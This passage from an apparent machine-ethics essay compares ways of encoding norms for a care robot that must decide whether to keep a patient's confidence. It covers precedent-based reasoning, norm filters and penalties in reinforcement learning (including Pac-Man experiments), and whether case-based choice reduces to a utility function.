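Weights also lack the connection with risk that cardinal utilities get from imagined lotteries. A weight of 3 for danger means only that, together with the other weights, it reproduces the recorded verdicts. A weight of 10 might reproduce them equally well, since both exceed the weight of 2 for competence. But if the machine multiplied the weight by a 30 percent chance that the danger is real, a weight of 3 would give 0.9 and a weight of 10 would give 3. Only the second result exceeds 2, so the machine would tell the doctor only if the weight were 10. Verdicts on cases whose facts are stated as certain can't determine which weight to use.

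So a system of this kind, like Russell's preference learner, works without a utility function specified in advance, but it still computes with scores. To make it act under risk, someone would have to give those scores a meaning that the cases alone don't supply. The reason model uses no scores, but it leaves more cases undecided.

### When a factor changes sides

In both Horty's model and the weighing system, a given reason always favours the same side. Jonathan Dancy, a leading moral particularist, denies that reasons work this way. He thinks moral questions have right answers but that we don't need principles to find them, because a fact that supports an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, a patient's request for secrecy usually favours silence, but if her son has threatened her into making it, the request may be a reason to tell her doctor.

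Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without rules, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. It received short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. Its task was to classify each case as permissible (1) or impermissible (−1). In his later simulations he trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more.

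The network received each description phrase by phrase. Guarini found that it learned far better when he trained it to give a verdict after each part of the description instead of only at the end, and some networks learned only this way. With this training, the network gives a verdict on "Jill kills Jack" before it receives the motive, then revises that verdict if the motive is self-defence.

Guarini concluded that rules of a kind still describe what the network does. He distinguishes total standards, which have no exceptions, from contributory standards, which say only that a feature counts for or against an action. On the version he favours, killing always counts against an action, but how much it counts depends on the rest of the case. He thinks this accounts for how reasons depend on context without going as far as Dancy does.

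The experiment can't settle their dispute, because the network learned from verdicts that Guarini supplied, and a network of this type could also learn verdicts in which a feature counts for an act in one case and against it in another. The experiment does show that a system can learn to sort cases without being given moral rules, as Dancy had suggested, and that it may still be possible to describe the result with rules afterwards.

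If Guarini is right about morality, the reason model needs only a small change. Suppose a patient is in danger but no treatment would help her. That makes the danger a much weaker reason for telling the doctor, but it isn't itself a reason for silence. In the reason model, the robot can distinguish a precedent only by citing a factor that favours the other side, so the designers would have to list "no treatment would help" as a factor for silence. The system of Alcaraz and colleagues handles this fact more naturally, as an attenuator.

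If Dancy is right, more of the model fails. The heart patient's case required the robot to report the next patient because repeatedly missing doses could only strengthen the case for telling. But the next patient's four missed doses may show that she has deliberately decided to stop treatment. Repetition would then support silence, and the robot would be wrong to treat her case as at least as strong as the precedent. Any inference from more factors on one side to a stronger case for that side fails for the same reason. Undercutters don't fully solve the problem, since they cancel a reason without turning it into a reason for the other side.

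The record of who decided what and why survives, as does the requirement that the robot treat two patients alike when nothing relevant separates them. Designers can also split a factor that favors telling in some cases and silence in others, so that "has repeatedly forgotten her medicine" counts for telling and "has repeatedly refused her medicine after discussing it" counts for silence. A particularist will reply that some further detail could reverse these factors too. That may be true of morality as a whole, but a care robot deals with a narrow range of situations, and its reviewers can search for reversals in advance by asking, for each factor, whether they can think of a patient for whom it would count the other way.

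## Norms as limits on a machine that pursues a goal

Most of a care robot's choices do not involve anyone's secrets. It has to decide which patient to visit first, whether to make the bed before fetching the water, and when to recharge. Norms and precedents rule out few of these options, and a numerical goal, such as finishing as many tasks as possible in a shift, is a reasonable way to choose among the rest. This suggests a mixed position, in which norms determine what the robot may do and the robot uses a numerical goal to choose among the permitted actions.

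The mixed position suits current engineering, because reinforcement learning already gives a machine a number to maximise. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, suggest that this makes today's AI utilitarian by design, though designers can still add norms and constraints. They can use a filter, which removes forbidden actions before the machine compares the remaining options against its goal, or a penalty, which leaves every action available but subtracts points when the machine breaks a norm.

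### Filters and penalties

Suppose the robot earns 10 points per task and loses 50 whenever it reveals a confidence. The heart patient's daughter offers to take over some chores if the robot tells her what her mother said about the missed doses. If that frees the robot for four extra tasks, telling her scores 40 − 50 = −10, so the robot keeps quiet. Five extra tasks make a tie, and with six, telling her scores 60 − 50 = 10, so the robot tells her. Raising the penalty to 500 only moves the break-even point to 50 tasks. A filter removes "tell the daughter" before the robot compares its options, so the robot keeps quiet however many extra tasks it could do.

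A large enough penalty can imitate the filter if the rewards are limited, which bears on whether a filter is a utility function in another form. If the robot can fit at most 40 extra tasks into a shift, earning 400 points, a penalty of 401 always stops it from disclosing the patient's private information. But the patient's privacy then depends on how fast the robot works. If the manufacturer doubles its speed and nobody revises the penalty, 80 extra tasks will earn 800 points, which is more than the penalty, so the robot will disclose the information.

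Filters are easy to describe but hard to build, because somebody has to specify which of the robot's movements and messages count as telling the doctor. The robot could reveal the missed doses by leaving a full pillbox on the table during the doctor's visit, or by ordering fewer refills. A filter that blocks only the spoken sentence would miss both, but one that blocks everything from which a doctor might infer the missed doses could stop the robot from ordering medicine at all. The filter also needs accurate information about the patient and a fallback for situations in which it would otherwise block every option.

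### Exceptions, conflicts and broken norms

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is a compact way to write norms. O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. F(p | q) means that p is prohibited when q holds, which is the same as O(not-p | q). P(p | q) explicitly permits p when q holds, as an exception to a prohibition. A "counts-as" norm links concrete acts to the terms that other norms use, such as a norm that showing the doctor a full pillbox counts as telling her.

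Someone breaks the obligation O(p | q) when q is true and p is false. Breaking it doesn't make it false, which is why a norm differs from a description of what the robot will do.

Exceptions are the simplest complication. The care robot's norms might include

F(tell | confidence) and P(tell | confidence and unconscious),

so that it may inform a paramedic when the patient has collapsed. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when one adds more facts, so learning that the patient is unconscious couldn't lift the ban. Defeasible deontic logic allows it to. In this logic a rule's conclusion normally holds, but another rule can block it.

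Norms can also conflict, as the reporting and confidentiality norms do after a third missed dose. The designers can rank the reporting norm higher, but they must still decide whether a robot that obeys it does wrong by breaking confidentiality. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, and sees no reason to penalise the parent. But Neufeld thinks a penalty may be appropriate when an agent's own actions created the conflict. If the care robot's late delivery caused the third missed dose, its designers might want it to lose points whichever norm it obeys, so that it learns to deliver on time.

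The hardest norms, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after another norm has been breached. For the care robot, one might be O(inform the patient | told), which requires the robot to tell the patient if it has revealed her secret. Suppose it can keep quiet, disclose the secret openly or disclose it without telling her. Keeping quiet is obligatory and the robot can take only one of these actions, so Neufeld's 2022 system would classify both kinds of disclosure as forbidden and penalise them equally. The robot would then have no incentive to be open. A separate penalty for each norm solves this. At 50 points per breach, the robot loses 50 points for open disclosure and 100 for secret disclosure.

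### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021 Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced a filter called the normative supervisor. At each step it translates the machine's situation and its norms into defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them. If every action breaks some norm, a "lesser evil" module recommends those that break the fewest.

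In a 2022 experiment, Neufeld compared this filter with a learned penalty in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves around a 5-by-3 grid, earns 500 points for eating all 11 food pellets, and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can eat the ghost for another 200 points. Under the norms, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. No norm banned eating ghosts outright.

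Neufeld trained the agent with a penalty, using the theorem prover to deduct a point whenever the agent did something forbidden. The agent kept its norm score separate from its game score. One version added the two scores with suitable weights, and another used the game score only to choose among the actions with the best norm score. Neufeld defined a policy as ethical if it does as well as possible on the norm score, and proved that the size of the deduction doesn't affect which policies are ethical. Multiplying every deduction by 50, for example, leaves the ranking of policies by norm score unchanged. The trade-off of five tasks per breach arises only when designers add breaches and tasks together with fixed weights.

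The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The two versions of the penalty produced identical results.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Penalty in training | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Filter during play | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the ghost-eating but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had planned its route without accounting for what the filter would block. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that doesn't detect that a road is private until it reaches the entrance, and has to turn back. With the penalty alone, the agent planned ahead but still ate about one ghost every seven games. Combining the two worked best, and the agent ate only one ghost, by accident, when Pac-Man ran into it while swallowing the power pellet.

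These figures partly reflect incomplete training. An agent with no norms can do everything a restricted agent can, so if it had learned to play as well as possible, it should have scored at least as much as the combined agent. Since the combined agent almost never ate a ghost, the penalised agent could have avoided most of those it ate. Neufeld's proof concerns the best possible policy, which a machine may not find.

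In a larger maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange, Pac-Man could get trapped between them and be forced to eat one. The agent without norms ate 1.67 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 with the filter, 0.034 with the weighted penalty and 0.021 with both. The version that put norms strictly first stayed where it started, because it would never eat a ghost if it never moved.

Then Neufeld added an exception that allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. The penalised agent kept avoiding both ghosts, because its description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colours. Once the description distinguished the colours, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones. A care robot would have the same problem with the paramedic exception if its software recorded that a patient had asked for secrecy but not whether she was conscious.

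### Finding the right penalty

The theorem prover is slow and the 2022 system couldn't handle secondary obligations, so Neufeld and two co-authors turned to restraining bolts, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt adds rewards for satisfying formulas about a whole sequence of events. A small automaton tracks each formula. For the care robot's reporting norm, the automaton would move one step for each missed dose and return to the start when the patient takes a dose.

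Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance can make an agent stall. A conditional norm counts as satisfied whenever its condition is absent, so the agent earns a reward for each such step, even if it makes no progress. In their example, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market but must not cut wood. Rewards shrink by a tenth with every step of delay. The compliance reward must exceed 103.1 per step to be worth more to the merchant than the wood. But at 60 or more, the merchant does better by staying in a bandits' den to collect it than by finishing the trip, so no reward can both prevent woodcutting and get the merchant to market. Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, so that an agent earns nothing by stalling.

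*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) removes the need to guess how large the penalties should be. The designers only rank the norms. An algorithm then computes the smallest penalties that make the agent minimise breaches of the top norm first, then of the next, and pursue its own goal last. The paper proves that an optimal agent with these penalties respects the ranking.

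They tested the method on the merchant but did not compare it with rival methods. In the first test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas, one of which lay across the only route there. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area but stayed out of another that led to more goods. A second test added a secondary obligation to hand over the goods if bandits attacked in a dangerous area. The merchant handed them over in the area it had to cross and still avoided the other.

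In the first test, the algorithm set the penalty for missing the sunset deadline at 15.5 and the penalty for entering danger at 57.5, even though the deadline ranked higher. Presumably the profits at the market already gave the merchant most of the incentive it needed to get there. The penalty reflects how much extra incentive the merchant needs to follow a norm in a particular environment, so it is a poor guide to the norm's moral importance.

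Computing those two numbers for one small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replaced the exact calculation with a search. For each set of norms, they trained neural networks in a bigger Pac-Man maze with 100 different sets of penalties and kept the set that gave the best behaviour. For the ban on eating ghosts, the chosen penalty was 1,637 points, although a ghost is worth only 200.

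With that ban, the number of ghosts eaten fell from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01. Average scores fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869, since ghosts are worth up to 800 points per game. Under two earlier methods, which use a logic-based planner to keep the agent within its norms, agents ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game. The new agents had more training, but they didn't need a model of the maze in advance, as the older methods do.

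The researchers also added a conflicting, higher-ranked norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, so the best it could do was eat exactly one ghost by then. Agents trained with one standard algorithm, PPO, came close. They failed to eat a ghost in time in 3.6 percent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average. Agents trained with another, DQN, failed to eat one in time in 41 percent of games and won only 18 percent. When the networks learned from images of the screen instead of prepared descriptions, training failed on all the sets of norms that contained this conflict.

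Neufeld and colleagues also argue against ranking norms strictly. If a self-driving car's first norm is to avoid collisions, and it can't collide with anything in the garage, then it will stay in the garage whatever its passenger wants. They propose to rate a policy by the formula

average score / best possible score + Σᵢ b^w(i) × (share of possible breaches of norm i avoided)

where w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b sets how steeply importance rises with rank. With b = 10, one percentage point of improvement on a norm counts as much as ten points on the norm ranked just below it. When they raised b in one test, the top norm gained slightly and the lower norm suffered many more breaches.

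This repair is sensible, but it reintroduces a penalty for breaking norms. The designers must again decide how many breaches of confidentiality are as bad as one missed report, and because the formula also includes task performance, enough extra work could in principle outweigh a breach. A strict filter needs no such penalty as long as the robot knows which actions break a norm. When an action only might break one, as every drive might lead to a collision, the designers need some way to decide how much risk to allow.

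### Learning from a moral judge

All these systems start from norms written in advance. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum and colleagues instead describe a filter that a person can build up by correcting the machine. They object to moral rewards because designers must score moral quality numerically and then combine those scores with scores for the task. They also doubt that a machine can justify its actions if it merely picks the highest reward.

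In their example, a robot must deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, and the robot will push someone in if it enters an occupied square on the bridge. It has a rule to wait when someone is on the bridge and a rule to rescue anyone who is drowning. Usually it can obey whichever applies. But if a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water, it can't follow both, and if it hasn't yet learned a ranking, it picks a rule at random. The filter then removes every move that doesn't fit the chosen rule, and ordinary reinforcement learning selects among the remaining moves.

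Suppose the robot waits. A "moral judge", who may be a bystander, tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the robot has no rule for rescuing a drowning person, it adds one. It then ranks this rule above the one it had followed, and the next time it goes to the rescue. The judge supplies a verdict with a reason, as a precedent does in Horty's model, and doesn't need to say how much worse drowning is than a fall from the bridge.

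Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the machine's own reasons from actions supported by the reasons that actually exist. A robot with a bad rule can therefore be justified by its own reasons and still do the wrong thing. Whether the robot learns good rules depends on the judge who gives it feedback. If two judges disagree, as the cardiologist and the patients' advocate do about danger and competence, no consistent ranking can incorporate both judges' feedback. The 2024 proposal leaves inconsistent feedback to future work and would begin with an automated judge that follows a handwritten ranking. With that judge, the robot would only rediscover norms that its designers already had.

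The original proposal included no experiment, but *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent since built on it. The proposal also assumes that the robot can recognise the morally relevant facts and can tell which moves begin a rescue and which amount to waiting. For a care robot, these are the same difficulties that any filter has with the pillbox on the table.

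### Can a machine pick up norms by watching?

A preference learner of Russell's kind infers a reward function from what people do, so it seems to need no written norms. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticise the turn to inverse reinforcement learning as a way to guarantee ethical AI. They argue that people and machines need a hybrid architecture that can represent norms explicitly, both for basic social coordination and for reasoning with each other about morality.

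The care robot example helps show why one might agree. Suppose the robot watches nurses who never phone relatives about missed doses. The nurses may be following a confidentiality norm, or they may just dislike making phone calls. If both hypotheses predict silence 95 percent of the time, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many silent nurses the robot observes. The difference matters when a daughter asks about a missed dose at the bedside, because only the confidentiality norm would then give a nurse reason to stay silent.

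Secondary obligations are even harder to learn this way. Conscientious nurses seldom betray a confidence, so the robot will rarely see what a nurse ought to do after betraying one. With a reward function, a patient who asks why the robot refused her daughter also gets only a number to dispute, rather than the reason a written norm would provide.

The best reply is that rewards can represent norms if the machine keeps track of the right facts. Restraining bolts do this with automata that record what has happened, and the merchant obeyed a secondary obligation while computing only with rewards and penalties. A preference learner could likewise include "nurses have a norm against telling" among its hypotheses and learn from what nurses say as well as what they do.

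This reply refutes the claim that rewards can't encode norms. It gives less support to the idea that a machine could learn the norms from behaviour alone, because with restraining bolts people wrote the norms first and an algorithm then found the penalties. A preference learner that uses explicit norms and people's explanations of them is close to the hybrid that Arnold and colleagues recommend.

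### Choosing norms by the values they serve

People can also use numbers earlier, when they decide which norms to adopt. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. They start from a list of candidate norms, the relations between them (some may be incompatible), a society's preferences among moral values, and the extent to which each norm promotes each value. They then use a standard solver to look for the set of norms that best serves the values. In later work Serramia applies a method of this kind to a case based on the European Value Study, a survey of what Europeans believe and care about.

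Suppose a hospital must choose between two incompatible norms for its robot. "Never tell without consent" scores 1 for privacy and −0.5 for safety, and "tell after three missed doses" scores −0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.6 for privacy and 0.4 for safety, the consent norm scores higher, 0.40 to 0.08. With the weights reversed, the reporting norm scores higher, 0.32 to 0.10. The choice switches when privacy's weight passes about 48 percent, so a hospital that cares roughly equally about the two values has to set their weights uncomfortably precisely.

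In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar present this quantitative approach alongside a qualitative one and discuss how both might apply to other problems. A qualitative method is attractive because it needs less information. The hospital might specify only that privacy matters more than safety and that the consent norm protects privacy better. If the more important value always comes first, that is enough to select the consent norm. But the hospital would get the same answer if the consent norm protected privacy only slightly better and led to many more deaths. The quantitative method can take the size of these effects into account, provided somebody can justify the numbers.

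Whichever method the hospital uses, its board weighs norms such as privacy and safety against each other at a meeting, where patients can object before the robot acts. If the board then installs the winning norm as a filter, the robot will never weigh a patient's secret against its chores.

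## Whether case-based choice amounts to a hidden utility function

A critic can object that the care robot that follows precedents and the one that uses Peterson's map both maximise utility, even though nobody assigned utilities for either. If a robot's verdicts are consistent, we can rank its options by what it would choose, give higher-ranked options higher numbers, and describe the robot as picking the option with the highest number. On this view, the hospital's cases and norms were an indirect way of writing a utility function, so case-based norms are not a real alternative to utility functions.

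Much of this is right. The theorem behind it has a short proof, which also reveals how little the numbers add.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

The theorem applies to any ranking of countably many options, meaning options that can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. If the ranking is complete and transitive, there is a function u such that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

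Dean proves this in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of economics lecture notes, by going down the list and giving each option a number that ranks it correctly against the options already numbered. Suppose silence comes first on the care robot's list and gets 0. Telling the doctor ranks lower, so it gets −1, and asking the patient again ranks between them, so it gets −0.5. A suitable number always exists for the next option, because only finitely many options have numbers so far and there is always another real number between any two. Earlier numbers never have to change, so every pair of options ends up in the right order.

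Completeness ensures that each new option has a place relative to all the earlier ones, and transitivity ensures that those places don't conflict. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the options, a single formula also does the job:

u(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ, summed over every n for which x ranks at least as high as xₙ

A higher-ranked option ranks at least as high as everything the lower one does, and also as itself, so its sum is larger.

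The proof starts from a finished ranking, so someone or something has to settle all the comparisons before the numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes ordinal numbers as a convenient tool that represents no information beyond the ranking.

### Restating moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers do something similar when they "consequentialise" a theory, which means restating it as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. James Dreier's method is to count any feature of an action that is relevant under the theory as part of the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. For the care robot, "the robot has revealed a secret" would become part of the outcome.

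The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes three motives for restating a moral theory in consequentialist form. Some philosophers want to keep what they find compelling in utilitarianism without its implausible verdicts. Others want to apply decision theory to a moral theory that doesn't use numbers, and don't mind if the restatement misrepresents the theory's reasons. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant, because theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Critics of case-based ethics argue in much the same way that choosing by cases is equivalent to maximizing a utility function that gives the same verdicts.

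But restatement works in both directions. As the encyclopedia points out, one can also "Kantianize" utilitarianism by starting from the view that right actions show proper respect for humanity, then adding that an action shows such respect exactly when it maximises happiness. Any utility function can likewise be restated as a file with one judged case for every possible situation, in which the verdict is always the option with the highest utility. The utility maximiser can then be described as following precedents. If a method were empty because it could be restated in other terms, utility functions would be as empty as cases.

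Some theories also resist restatement. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes such that, in every situation, the theory permits all and only the options that rank at least as high as every alternative. He proves that a theory passes this test exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** the theory permits the same options whoever is choosing.
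- **No moral dilemmas:** every situation contains at least one permitted option.
- **Dominance:** if the theory permits x and forbids y in one situation, it never permits y in any situation where x is available.

A rule that forbids a robot from revealing a secret, even to stop two other robots from revealing secrets, breaks agent neutrality because it gives each robot a different aim. The robots then can't all share one ranking, but each could still have its own. Only the other two conditions matter to whether a single machine has a hidden utility function.

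As an example of a theory that breaks dominance, Brown gives a rule that permits any outcome with at least 80 percent as much well-being as every alternative. If the outcomes are worth 120, 100 and 80, the rule permits 100 and forbids 80. If 60 replaces 120, it permits both 100 and 80.

The two conditions produce a ranking if we say that one option ranks at least as high as another when the robot may choose it with only those two available. The absence of dilemmas makes this ranking complete, and dominance makes it transitive. Suppose transitivity failed because, with only two options available each time, the robot may tell the doctor rather than keep quiet, and may tell a relative rather than the doctor, but must keep quiet rather than tell a relative. When all three options are available, dominance forbids telling the relative, because the robot could keep quiet. If telling the doctor were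 still allowed, dominance would forbid telling the relative rather than the doctor, contrary to our assumption, so telling the doctor is forbidden too. If keeping quiet were still allowed, dominance would forbid telling the doctor rather than keeping quiet, which again contradicts our assumption. All three options are therefore forbidden, which is a dilemma, and we assumed there were none.

This gives the critic's word "consistent" a precise meaning. Suppose a machine could face any finite set of options drawn from a countable list. Some utility function over those options describes its choices if they satisfy both conditions, and none does if they violate either.

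### Dilemmas, cycles and acts beyond duty

Suppose the hospital's norms absolutely forbid the robot to reveal a secret or to leave a patient in mortal danger, and one patient's situation forces it to do one or the other. The norms then forbid every option. A rule to maximise utility would permit at least one, because among finitely many options there is always one with the highest utility.

Brown argues that leaving the two options unranked, so that neither ranks at least as high as the other, doesn't preserve the dilemma, because an option is among the best if no other option ranks above it. A tourist who wants to see one of Britain's most impressive sights can't complain about Salisbury Cathedral merely because nobody can say how it compares with Stonehenge. On this understanding, both of the robot's options are permissible.

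According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peterson has suggested another way to handle cyclic rankings. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then all three options are wrong, because each is outranked by another. This keeps the idea of a ranking but gives up the utility function, since u(A) can't be both larger and smaller than u(C).

The robot will still choose an action. Neufeld's normative supervisor, for example, recommends the actions that break the fewest norms, and an observer could assign numbers that match this behaviour. But those numbers wouldn't record that the chosen action was still wrong, which the hospital needs to know when deciding whether to apologise to the patient.

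Choices between pairs can also form cycles. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. The options are to cure a young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose we should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment. No utility function over the three options fits all these judgments. The example doesn't settle whether somebody could exploit a machine that chooses this way.

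Acts beyond duty are hard to represent with a utility function for a different reason. At the end of her shift, a nurse may go home or stay with a frightened patient, and staying is morally better. If only the acts with the highest utility are permissible, giving both options equal utility implies that staying is no better, while giving staying a higher utility makes going home wrong.

Consequentialisers usually respond with two rankings. Under Schefflerian utilitarianism, an act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on both the utility of everyone except the agent and a total that counts the agent's own utility ten times. Suppose going home is worth 2 to the nurse and staying is worth 5 to the patient. Going home scores 0 on the first measure and 20 on the second, while staying scores 5 on both. Neither option wins on both measures, so the nurse may do either, but staying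 ranks higher on the first because it does more good for others.

By the encyclopedia's own account, the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary. Because the theory uses two functions, the critic can also no longer claim that it maximises a single one. Brown shows that a simpler theory of this type violates dominance. A care robot may have no interests of its own to sacrifice, so it may not need this distinction for its own conduct, but it would need the distinction to advise a nurse.

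### When absolute priority defeats a utility function

An ordinal utility function can represent absolute priorities on any finite or even countable list of options. If the number of tasks is limited, a large enough deduction per secret revealed gives secrecy absolute priority over tasks, as with the penalty that imitated a filter. If the number of tasks t is unlimited, the utility can be t/(t + 1) minus the number of secrets revealed. The fraction always stays below 1, so no number of tasks can make up for revealing one more secret.

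Strict priority can rule out a utility function when the quantity with priority varies continuously. Suppose the robot ranks its options first by how many minutes a patient spends in pain, which can be any positive real number, and uses secrecy only to break ties. Each duration has two possible outcomes, with the secret kept or revealed, and a utility function must leave a gap between their numbers. The gaps for different durations can't overlap, because the robot always prefers a shorter duration. Each gap contains a rational number (one that can be written as a fraction), so there would have to be at least as many rational numbers as durations. But the positive real numbers, unlike the rational numbers, can't all be put in a list, so no such function exists. Dean uses this argument for the standard textbook example.

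A continuous quantity does not by itself rule out a utility function. If the robot ranked options only by minutes of pain, preferring fewer, its utility could be the negative of that number. A complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function exactly when there is a countable set of reference options such that, whenever x ranks above y, some reference option z ranks no higher than x and no lower than y.

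Probabilities cause a problem for a utility function even with only three outcomes. Suppose the best outcome is "secret kept, 40 tasks done", with a utility of 1, the middle one is "secret kept, no tasks done", with a utility of m, and the worst is "secret revealed", with a utility of 0. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p, and otherwise the worst, has an expected utility of p, so it beats the middle outcome whenever p exceeds m. A robot that gives secrecy absolute priority would refuse the gamble at every p below 1, even 0.999999. So m would have to be 1, which would make 40 completed tasks worth nothing.

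One response is to use infinite values. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a consequentialiser might restate an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But infinity isn't a real number, and in ordinary arithmetic with infinities, a 1 percent chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 50 percent chance. Peterson has discussed a possible solution using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities of different sizes.

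These exceptions do little to help the designer of a real robot, whose software can store only finitely many values. If its probabilities change in steps of one in a million and it can do at most 40 tasks, a penalty per secret worth slightly more than 40 million tasks reproduces the absolute priority exactly.

### A third option that reverses the choice

Dominance offers Peterson a better answer. His map shows choice situations, which include the available options, so adding an option can move the robot's case on the map.

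Suppose the nearest prototype governs on the hospital's earlier map, which has autonomy prototypes at (1, 4) and (2, 5) and precaution prototypes at (4, 2) and (5, 1). If the robot can only keep quiet about the heart patient or tell her doctor, reviewers find the situation similar to other cases about confidences and place it at (2, 3). If the robot can also call an ambulance, the situation reminds them of cases about how strongly to respond to a danger, and they place it at (3, 3). An ambulance would be excessive, but telling the doctor is a reasonable precaution.

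| Available options | Distance to nearest autonomy prototype | Distance to nearest precaution prototype | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet, tell the doctor | 1.41 | 2.24 | Keep quiet |
| Keep quiet, tell the doctor, call an ambulance | 2.24 | 1.41 | Tell the doctor |

The robot never calls an ambulance, but having the option to call one reverses its choice between staying silent and telling the doctor. To explain both choices, a utility function would have to rank silence both above and below telling the doctor.

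The choices violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in a larger set also be permissible in any smaller set that contains it. The robot may tell the doctor when it has three options but not when it has only two. The choices also violate Brown's dominance condition, because in the smaller set silence is permitted and telling the doctor is forbidden.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) illustrates the same pattern with a seemingly irrational diner, who picks apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on learning that chocolate mousse is also available. But Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a polite guest never takes the biggest piece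 of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one. If the big piece is removed, the medium one is the biggest, so she has to take the small one. A care robot with a norm against taking the most intrusive available measure would behave the same way.

The reviewers' reason for moving the case determines whether the heart patient's robot has a good reason to reverse its choice. If an ambulance is available only because a nurse on the phone considers the symptoms serious, the extra option is evidence of danger. If the word "ambulance" merely made the reviewers think of emergencies, the map has a defect that the hospital should fix.

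Not every case-based or norm-following machine behaves like this. Horty's basic model has only two outcomes, so nobody can add a third. A machine also satisfies dominance if its filter forbids the same actions whatever else is available, at least one action is always permitted, and it uses a fixed numerical goal to choose among the permitted actions. The critic is therefore right about some of these machines.

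### Redescribing the options

The critic can reply that "tell the doctor when no ambulance is available" and "tell the doctor when one is" are different options. The contradiction disappears if staying silent when there is no ambulance and telling the doctor when there is one each get a utility of 1, and everything else gets 0.

Dietrich and List show that a ranking can always represent case-based choices if we pair each option with the context in which it occurs, then rank the permitted pairs above the forbidden ones. Each pair occurs in only one context, so choices in different contexts can't conflict. Contraction consistency then holds, but only because no pair appears in more than one set.

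But this makes the utility claim trivial. A robot that consulted a table of random numbers in each new situation would also maximise utility in this sense, because no choice it made could count as evidence against the claim. Brown adds that when a ranking depends on the available options, many rankings fit the choices equally well, because the choices don't determine how to compare options from different situations. So there is no single thing that the robot maximises.

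A more limited redescription is easier to defend. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, which isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. He therefore thinks a model of realistic preferences should describe alternatives in enough detail to include everything that matters to the agent. For the care robot, we might add to each option only the principle that governs the case. This would distinguish "tell the doctor in a precaution case" from "tell the doctor in an autonomy case".

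The utility claim would then have some content, because it would imply that the robot makes the same choice in every precaution case with the same options. But one would need Peterson's map to identify the precaution cases, so the utility function would depend on the method that the critic wanted it to replace.

### Peterson's answer to the critic

Peterson says it is an open question whether some real-valued utility function could mimic his proposal, and that the answer depends on how we understand the ranking of principles. The ambulance example suggests that it also depends on how finely we describe the options. If "tell the doctor" is the same option in both situations, some maps match no utility function. If each option includes its whole context, a utility function can always mimic the map, as long as the map permits something in each situation and the situations are countable.

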